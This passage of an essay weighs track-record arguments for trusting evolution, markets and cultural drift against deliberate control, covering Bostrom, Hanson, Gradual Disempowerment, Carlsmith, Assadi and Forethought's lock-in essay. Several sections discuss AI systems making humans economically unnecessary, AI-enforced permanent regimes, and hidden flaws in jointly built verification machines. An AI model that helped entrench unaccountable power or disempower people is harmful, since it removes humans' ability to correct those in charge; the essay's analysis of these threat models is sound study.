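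How much the record should reassure us depends heavily on what we believed at the start. If inventions are like balls drawn from an urn, with black balls the dangerous ones, consider someone who has drawn 10,000 balls without a black one and who began, like Laplace, by treating every proportion of black balls as equally likely. For this person, the chance that the next ball is black is only 1 in 10,002, but the chance of at least one black ball in the next 10,000 draws is 10,000/20,001, or about one half. A second person, who began with an even chance that the urn held no black balls, would now be almost certain that it held none, and would put the chance of drawing one in the next 10,000 at about 1 in 20,000. Both calculations also assume that later inventions are no more dangerous than earlier ones, which is doubtful when each generation of inventors has more power than the last.

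Inventors have more foresight than the comparison implies. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions for gene splicing before the technique was in wide use. But such foresight has limits. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients.

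The urn analogy also leaves out that one invention can make another less dangerous. If doctors could produce a new vaccine in a few weeks, an engineered virus that would be a black ball today might become a grey one. Some inventions also reduce natural risks. In 2022, NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. These benefits are good reasons not to stop inventing. But if the natural risk of extinction is already below 1 in 14,000 a year, protection from nature cannot make up for an invention that adds a risk of 1 in 1,000.

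Bostrom's hypothesis is also conditional. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, summarises it as the claim that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semianarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, nations cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives. Whether a technology is a black ball therefore depends partly on the civilisation that develops it. Critics often take Bostrom to be calling for mass surveillance. One reader replied in a comment on the essay that he says only that surveillance would be necessary if a certain kind of biological weapon turned out to be possible, and that the case for it is only as strong as the hypothesis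 is probable.

### Cultural drift

Hanson believes that human culture has already lost the conditions that made it work. Unlike Bostrom, who worries about a process that is becoming more powerful, he worries about one that is becoming weaker. In *Our Big Oops*, a post from February 2025, he argues that natural selection among cultures keeps them suited to their circumstances only if there are enough cultures and selection is strong enough. The number of cultures and the strength of selection needed depend on how fast circumstances change and how much cultures change for internal reasons.

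According to Hanson, these conditions were all favourable in 1700. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he describes hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with about a thousand people living close to starvation. If one of them adopted a harmful marriage custom, war or famine soon destroyed it and its neighbours took over the land. The world's population was doubling only about once in a thousand years, and people mostly tried to live as their parents had. Since then, governments have merged the peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones, and Hanson thinks that the world's elites now share a single culture. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, people admire activists who change the culture, and cultures rarely die out.

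A simple model shows why both variety and selection matter. Each culture has a 5 per cent chance per generation of dropping a useful custom, and cultures without the custom leave half as many successors as cultures with it. The share of cultures without it settles at 0.05/0.5, or 10 per cent, because neighbours keep replacing the ones that fail. If peace and wealth cut the disadvantage from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, the custom eventually disappears everywhere, since cultures drop it as fast as selection can restore it. If there is only one culture, selection has nothing to act on, and the chance that the custom survives 50 generations is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. The model assumes that nobody notices the mistake and revives the custom. People are less likely to do so when they do not know what the custom was for.

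Hanson worries about norms and laws that whole societies enforce. Selling a kidney, for example, is legal only in Iran, so other countries cannot learn much about whether it is a good idea. He exempts things that individuals and firms can vary on their own, such as software or delivery methods, where he thinks innovation is faster than ever. He argues that selection between large units matters more than selection within them, and points out that most living species descend from ones in fragmented habitats such as coral reefs. He calls this effect substantial but gives no figure for it, and norms can spread between countries far more easily than genes can between species.

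His main evidence is the worldwide fall in birth rates. He also suspects that drift contributes to rising mental illness, excessive regulation and overspending on education and medicine, but each of these has many other possible causes. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline, and innovation to stop. Insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, would then come to make up most of the world's population. North America has about 400,000 Amish, and their number has been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate there would be 8 billion in just under 300 years, if they found enough land and their children stayed Amish.

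Hanson has kept to this view, titling a September 2026 post "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift". In October, Hanson wrote that "our civilizations may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find ways other than mass death and fragmentation to drive adaptation.

The interviewer's own essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, accepts that we live in a badly adapted culture but doubts that innovation will collapse. Hanson's forecast relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, and Charles Jones, who built one of the main models, says his results are not a forecast. The essay also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose work on cultural evolution Hanson draws on. Boyd thinks that innovation now depends more on universities and laboratories than on the number of people. He would worry about a world of 100,000 people, but ten billion seems plenty to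 him. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Hanson also accepts that cheap enough human-level AI could keep innovation going as the population falls, but he doubts that it will arrive in time. The essay finds this too pessimistic, which is the more convincing view given how much research work AI systems already do.

It is also unclear how far variety has fallen. The surveys of 76 national cultures mentioned earlier found that values had diverged since 1981. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, report that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations are still more culturally diverse today, despite pressures towards uniformity. Both findings suggest that a single world culture is some way off, though neither refutes Hanson, who is mostly talking about elites and the norms they enforce everywhere.

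A larger problem is that Hanson judges cultures by how adaptive they are rather than by whether people endorse the outcomes. He lists democracy, leisure, travel, less war and less dominance among the likely results of drift, but many people would call those the best parts of the record. The system that kept peasant cultures adaptive also worked by killing people who lived in maladaptive ones. Most of the rise in living standards happened while selection among cultures was weakening, so the rise cannot have required strong selection.

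Hanson answers that lineages with maladaptive behaviour disappear, so anyone who wants their descendants to achieve something should first want them to survive. This is a fair point about what will last. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* notes that we want to protect some of our values from natural selection, even though, on Hanson's account, resisting natural selection endangers them. This conflict is limited, because a culture only has to be adaptive enough overall. A community that valued free inquiry could keep that value if it also raised enough children to replace itself.

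### When economies and states no longer need people

In Hanson's account, cultures stop promoting survival because selection among them is too weak. Competition can also stop serving people while remaining fierce, because the winners no longer need people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could have this effect on economies, states and cultures, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

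Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies and states have served human interests fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep people alive, reasonably well educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

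In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Businesses mostly make what ordinary people want because they have wages to spend. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left others to people. If AI could do nearly every task better than people, wages would largely disappear, and businesses would have much less reason to produce what wage earners want.

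The argument about states is similar. A ruler who cares only about revenue will build schools if educating the population costs 15 units and makes workers productive enough to pay 30 more in tax. If AI systems come to do most of the work and education adds only 5 units of tax, the ruler would lose 10 units by paying for schools, and the same concern for revenue would lead the ruler to close them.

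Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources and can ignore their citizens because they hardly tax them. The comparison is suggestive but not decisive. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries more authoritarian, though other political scientists disagree. But even the most oil-dependent governments have needed human soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. A state with automated security forces would not have that limit either, so the danger may be greater than it has been in oil states.

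Needing people's labour has not always led rulers to treat them well. Slave owners in the American South depended on the labour of the people they enslaved. Labour gives people power when they can withhold it by striking, emigrating or working badly. Rulers therefore have a reason to treat people well when they need willing workers, and better surveillance and coercion could remove that need even while there was still plenty of work for humans to do.

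Cultural ideas have needed people to believe and spread them, so an idea that harms its believers badly enough runs out of them. The Shakers, an American religious group that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if AI systems wrote, spread and responded to most cultural material, an idea could flourish without living believers, which would remove this limit on the harm it did.

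Kulveit and colleagues argue that one system may not correct another. If people lost their wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state for everything just when it no longer depended on them. Companies that profited from AI could also use their money to lobby against the tax. And a country that gave up some of the economic benefits of AI to keep its people in charge might fall behind countries that did not.

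People could retain power in other ways, such as by owning the AI systems and living on the profits, as shareholders do now. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's reply that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost it over several generations and mostly stayed rich, which many people would happily accept. Pensioners are a more encouraging example, since they do little paid work yet are among the best-protected groups in many democracies. However, they have votes, savings and working relatives, and nobody knows how long votes would protect a whole population that produced nothing the state needed.

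Later work has developed and criticised the idea. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the scenario as a chain of events in which capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the chain, through managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. The weakest link is the step from job loss to destitution, which happens only if savings, ownership and public support all fail as well. The argument about states is meant to explain why public support might fail.

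*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller AI-related harms weaken society until some event makes it collapse. It points out that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs a defence, because the factories and power stations that supply AI rely on stable societies, and mass unemployment could bring riots, a collapse in demand or governments elected to stop the process. But an interruption helps only if it comes while people still have enough power to use it.

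### Checking the mechanism

These arguments suggest testing any good record by identifying the mechanism that connected the process to good outcomes and checking whether it still operates. The test can support optimism or pessimism, and it often gives different results for different parts of the same record.

Clean water and antibiotics both helped reduce child mortality. Keeping sewage out of drinking water prevents cholera as well now as it did in 1900, wherever the pipes are in good repair. Antibiotics cure pneumonia by killing bacteria, but bacteria evolve resistance, and companies have brought few new kinds of antibiotic to market in recent decades. Although the two records look equally good, we should be more confident that cholera will remain rare in cities with good waterworks than that pneumonia will remain easy to cure.

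Naming the mechanism is usually the hard part, because several may have operated together. Suppose we are 70 per cent confident that governments served their people because they needed their labour, and 30 per cent confident that elections and habits of fairness would have been enough. Suppose also that the chance of a good outcome is 95 per cent if the true mechanism still operates and 50 per cent if it doesn't. If the need for labour disappeared, the chance would be

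0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.635.

This figure is far below 95 per cent but well above the 50 per cent that would follow if we were certain about the mechanism. A critic could raise it further by showing that elections matter more than Kulveit and colleagues think, without disputing anything they say about AI.

The test also affects what to measure. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking the share of national income that AI produces, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how well voting still changes what governments do. These figures could show the mechanism weakening while living standards were still rising. In their simple model, automation first raises wages, then makes them collapse before machines have taken over every task, so wages would look best shortly before they collapsed.

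## Whether deliberate control would do better

Even if the conditions that produced the good record are disappearing, deliberate control might make matters worse. A fair comparison is between the process and the control people would actually exercise, including their mistakes.

### Changing what is fit

If evolution were heading towards one of Bostrom's two disasters, a society could try to stop the harmful types from appearing, but he would keep prevention for clear cases, such as a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values. Copying errors would be easy to prevent, because an upload could check every copy against the original before running it. But new types also arise when minds learn, grow up, gain abilities or combine their modules. A society could prevent this only by banning experiment and reorganisation, and Bostrom thinks such a static world would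 be undesirable in itself. Some people who would happily give up leisure to multiply are also already alive, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them.

Bostrom's main proposal is to change which types are fit. He denies that this would mean propping up the weak, because laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already help determine who multiplies. A government could ban outsourcing, but it would lose everything outsourcing produces. Bostrom would rather tax it and subsidise minds that stay whole and conscious, so that outsourcing continues where it is most useful. A government could leave harmless types alone, just as people live alongside many other species and benefit from them.

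The size of the tax depends on how large the disadvantage is. Suppose that eudaemonic agents and their rivals are equally rich, and that the eudaemonic agents' wealth grows by 2 per cent a generation and their rivals' by 3 per cent. If a government takes about 0.5 per cent of the rivals' wealth each generation and gives it to the eudaemonic agents, both groups grow by 2.5 per cent. If the rivals' wealth instead doubled every generation, the government would have to take nearly a quarter of it.

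### Why not leave it to the market?

An economist might object that the eudaemonic life needs no subsidy, because people who value it will spend their own money on it. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough.

First, property rights are imperfect. Powerful rivals might rob eudaemonic agents openly or lobby for laws that take their property. Eudaemonic agents could do the same to their rivals, but they would probably lose more than they gained because they are less productive. Nobody yet owns the rest of the universe, so it would go to whoever got there first.

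Second, values change. If 1 per cent of eudaemonic agents' descendants lost interest in the eudaemonic life each generation and nobody converted the other way, only 37 per cent would still care about it after 100 generations.

Third, the survival of eudaemonic agents into the distant future is a public good, so people can benefit from it without contributing. Suppose that a million people each value it at 100 units, and that it would be secure if each of them gave 10. One person's gift improves the odds by perhaps one in a million, which is worth 0.0001 units to the giver, so a self-interested person keeps the 10 units. If everyone does this, the eudaemonic type disappears, even though a compulsory levy would have left each person 90 units better off.

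The first two problems affect governments as well as markets. Officials can steal, and the people who set the tax can lose interest in what it was meant to protect. Free riding is a better argument for public action, because a tax solves it. But free riding only affects people's wish that others live well in the distant future, and someone who loves music will pay for her own violin lessons whatever her neighbours do.

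### Why only a singleton could keep it up

A single country could adopt this policy, but Bostrom argues that selection would then reappear among countries. If two states start equally rich, and one uses the tax above and grows by 2.5 per cent a generation while the other contains only fast-growing rivals and grows by 3 per cent, the first will have 1 per cent of the world's wealth after about 940 generations. With uploads, a generation might last only days. The first state might also abandon its policy long before then, because its leaders could foresee this decline. A singleton would have no outside competitors, so it could accept less than maximum productivity.

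Rivalry between states does not always work so quickly. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and fossil fuel pollution makes their workers ill. These countries have not lost much ground to competitors as a result. He suggests that technology now changes too fast for selection to take full effect on any one set of institutions, and that selection could catch up if technological change slowed.

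Bostrom says a singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, or even a shared moral code that included its own means of enforcement. He warns that it could become a permanent global tyranny. People have fled past dictatorships for other countries, and foreign armies have overthrown some of them, but neither could happen under a global one. Without competitors, a singleton could protect leisure, but nothing outside it would force it to correct its mistakes.

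### Too much control and too little

Carlsmith treats this as a general dilemma. Coordination can end a race that everybody dislikes, but power maximisers do not want to stop, so people would have to prevent them from existing or from growing strong. That could mean forbidding certain values in new minds, or limiting reproduction, space travel, new technology and weapons. This reminds him of Cronus, the Greek god who swallowed his children because a prophecy said one of them would overthrow him.

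He is unsure whether such control is possible, because selection operates at many levels at once, including inside whatever body is in charge. For example, a ministry that seeks a larger budget for its own sake may grow faster than one that only tries to do its job.

He also asks whether control would be desirable if it were possible. People who call for it tend to imagine their favourite version and may get a different one. The worst version would be totalitarian, but control could also bring stagnation, incompetence and a uniform world culture with no way to discover that it was wrong. Those in charge might keep newcomers out, as a guild or a monopoly does. After the king of Portugal turned him down, Columbus could take his plan to Spain, but under a single world authority the first refusal would have been final. That would have been far better for the people of the Caribbean, so letting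 newcomers in is not always good.

The case for a singleton depends on how bad a tyranny would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose that unrestrained competition scores 40 on a scale where a well-run singleton scores 90 and a tyrannical one 0. The singleton is then the better bet if it has more than a 44 per cent chance of being well run. If the tyranny would cause enough suffering to score −100, the required chance rises to 74 per cent. Carlsmith concludes that, despite the risks, the best futures would need a good deal of constraint on competition, at least where power maximisers are concerned.

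### The record of deliberate control

Coercive eugenics was an attempt to steer human evolution directly. More than half of the American states passed laws under which surgeons sterilised over 60,000 people in the twentieth century. The Nazi government had about 400,000 people sterilised and later murdered disabled patients.

The policy would not have achieved even its own aim. Suppose that a recessive condition, which affects only people with two copies of a gene variant, occurs in 1 person in 10,000. For every affected person, about 200 healthy people carry one copy. If a government sterilised every affected person in every generation, halving the frequency of the condition would still take about 41 generations, or a thousand years. The geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917, before most of the sterilisations.

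Collectivised agriculture killed far more people. From 1929, Soviet officials forced most of the country's 25 million peasant households into collective farms. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, and the numbers of cattle and horses fell by about half. The famine of 1932–33 killed some five to nine million people. China set up its communes in 1958, and estimates of deaths in the famine that followed mostly range from 15 to 45 million.

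The political scientist James Scott explained such disasters in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials simplify a society so that they can count, tax and direct it. A few huge farms are easier to manage from a capital than millions of small plots, but simplifying discards practical local knowledge, such as which corner of a field floods in spring. (Hayek made a similar point about undesigned rules.) Scott thought that simplification became catastrophic when combined with excessive faith in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. In China, frightened local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, and the government based its share of the grain on those reports. After 1978, the government let households farm their own plots again, and the grain harvest rose by a third in six years, although higher prices and more fertiliser also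 helped.

Planners can also act on a bad forecast. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview about his paper, Assadi argues that people who wrongly saw the modern world as Malthusian did great harm through policies such as China's one-child rule. The average number of children per Chinese woman had already fallen from nearly six to under three in the decade before the policy began.

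The eradication of smallpox is evidence in favour of deliberate control. The disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and there were still 10 to 15 million cases a year when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the campaign had cost about $300 million. The campaign originally planned to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population in every affected country. But a team in Nigeria that was short of vaccine found that it could stop outbreaks by tracing cases and vaccinating the people around them, and the campaign adopted this method.

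The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to phasing out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Countries have since cut their use of these chemicals by about 99 per cent. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

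Scott's account fits these successes quite well. Smallpox teams had a single, easily counted target, learned within weeks whether they had stopped an outbreak, and interfered little with people's lives. Most people also wanted to be vaccinated, though some vaccinators in South Asia used force. The negotiators in Montreal set limits and let companies look for substitutes, rather than trying to redesign the chemical industry.

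Inferring from the famines that planning always fails is another argument from track record, and it needs the same premises as the Panglossian view. One premise is that the sample is fair, but people remember famines more readily than planning successes such as sewers. Citing smallpox as evidence for planning is no fairer, since it is the only human disease that anyone has eradicated. The World Health Organization began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and abandoned that goal in 1969, partly because mosquitoes had evolved resistance to the insecticide DDT.

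The standard for judging the record also has to be independent of the planners, whose reports described the communes as a triumph. The record counts against future planning only if the conditions that made planning fail persist. Satellites can now measure a harvest without relying on frightened officials, which removes one cause of China's famine. They also make it easier to watch people who might resist, which strengthens another of Scott's conditions. "Planning" covers activities as different as vaccination and the seizure of farms, so generalising from one case to another is more like generalising about wax than about bismuth.

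### Choosing a future without a world government

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same amount of land, so their populations grew and they won fights over territory. Nobody at the time could have made a different choice for the whole species.

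He argues that three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a defensive advantage so great that each power can ignore the others. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

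Assadi supplies no figures, but values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would give a minimum of about 34 per cent. His claim that people would need a set of highly confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility is a little too strong. Someone who gave each safeguard a 78 per cent chance, if the earlier ones were absent, would get a minimum of only about 1 per cent. The formula also assumes that without a safeguard nobody chooses the outcome, but competition might be too weak to determine it. An evolutionary future could also turn out well, and a chosen one could turn out badly if a conqueror did the choosing.

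The middle possibility, coordination without a ruler, has some encouraging precedents. Assadi takes one from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting positions, and everyone moved along one spot each day. Enforcement was easy because anybody who cheated would be fishing in someone else's spot. Newfoundland's crews could not have copied this as easily, because there were many more of them, they came from several countries, and the fish they chased moved.

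States also find it hard to trust one another's promises. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some land. They could divide the land 60:40 and avoid the losses of a war. But the second country may fear that the first will grow stronger from its new land and soon demand the rest. Assadi discusses possible remedies, such as large deposits that a country would forfeit if it broke a treaty, or robots that both sides build to enforce the treaty.

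One party could hide a flaw in a jointly built machine and use it to deceive the others. In 2015, a programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear warhead inspection software that appeared to work properly but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program could pass an object containing very little nuclear material. Better technology may help people deceive one another just as much as it helps them verify promises.

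Defence can work without trust. Assadi suggests that the people of the Andaman Islands could remain hunter-gatherers partly because, for most of history, farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distances in space might one day protect whole civilisations in the same way. But a strong defence can also protect a government that mistreats its own people.

### Arrangements that never end

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, argues that the fact that no regime has lasted forever is poor evidence that a bad singleton would eventually fall. A long period of change can still end in a stable state, as when a roulette ball moves unpredictably and then settles into a slot. Past rulers lost control because they died, could not choose their successors' values, or faced rebellions, foreign rivals and inventions they had not foreseen. Advanced technology could remove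 all of these causes.

A government might train an AI system to enforce a constitution, store copies of the system in several places, and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. With similar technology, Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who could also design the next generation could make its members approve of the regime, and so would not need to spy on them.

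Rulers would not need the technology for permanent rule at the start. Forethought describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secure for ten years uses that time to become secure for another twenty, then forty, and so on. If it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, it has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, which together last over 10,000 years. A regime with a constant 1 per cent risk of collapse each year also has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving its first decade, but only about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000 years. The argument therefore depends on whether rulers can keep reducing the annual risk.

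Judging by history, many would try deliberate control. Forethought cites the crusade of 1209–29 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 people, and Stalin's purges of 1936–38, which killed around a million. Such efforts often failed. Mary I of England burned Protestants, but within a few years her sister Elizabeth had outlawed the Catholic Mass. Whether AI would change this depends on building systems whose goals stay fixed through years of learning, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

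Competition could produce permanent results as well. If star systems are easy to defend and belong to whoever arrives first, the winners of a short race could keep them indefinitely. A society that avoided planning because it feared lock-in might therefore get it anyway. Moral views have also often changed because young people disagreed with their parents, and parents who could choose their children's values might end this source of change, even without a dictator.

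### Between control and drift

An intermediate option is to restrict only the most dangerous variants and leave everything else to competition. Carlsmith accepts that if the dangerous values form a narrow range, people need only stop agents with those values from becoming powerful. This takes less enforcement than running a whole economy, but whoever chooses what to restrict must recognise the danger in advance. That is harder when the danger comes in degrees than when it is a single virus such as smallpox. For example, an agent can value growth slightly more than its neighbours do, and its successors can value it slightly more again.

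Enforcement also has to reach everyone who could build whatever is banned. In 1963, President Kennedy feared a world in which 15 to 25 countries had nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, partly because inspectors can look for the large plants that enrich uranium. Biological weapons are easier to hide. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from one of its laboratories and killed at least 66 people.

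Another option is to favour steps that people can undo. Bostrom suggests a safety pact for uploads who want to alter their own minds. An upload would first make a copy of herself and give it the power to reverse the change if it judged the result to be worse. The copy would judge by her old values, which matters because the alteration itself could make her approve of the result.

Being able to undo a step can matter a great deal. Suppose a reform has a 60 per cent chance of bringing 10 units of benefit a year for 50 years, and a 40 per cent chance of doing 20 units of harm a year over the same period. If the reform is permanent, it loses 100 units on average. If people can tell after one year whether it is harmful, and cancel it if so, it gains 292 on average. If they can't tell until 30 years have passed, the average gain falls to 60.

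Reversible steps require less foresight than a ban, because nobody has to predict the result, but they require someone who can recognise a bad result in time and still has the power to cancel the reform. Some steps cannot be made reversible. A spaceship travelling at nearly the speed of light cannot be called back, and some CFCs stay in the air for about a century after production ends.

A third approach is to keep many different societies going, watch how they fare and copy the ones that do well. This requires the least foresight about which way of life is best, and it would also preserve the cultural variety that Hanson thinks adaptation needs. But it works only if failures don't spread. Suppose ten independent societies each have a 30 per cent chance of making a disastrous choice. The chance that all ten are ruined is about 6 in a million if each disaster harms only the society that chose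 it, but 97 per cent if any one disaster would destroy them all, as an engineered plague might.

Variety therefore protects well against bad marriage laws but poorly against unsafe laboratories. It also doesn't stop a power maximiser from conquering its neighbours unless they can defend themselves or agree to act together. Monitoring helps only if somebody can respond to what it finds. Scientists were able to detect and report the banned CFC in 2018 because their instruments were already sampling the air, but they needed China's government to close the factories.
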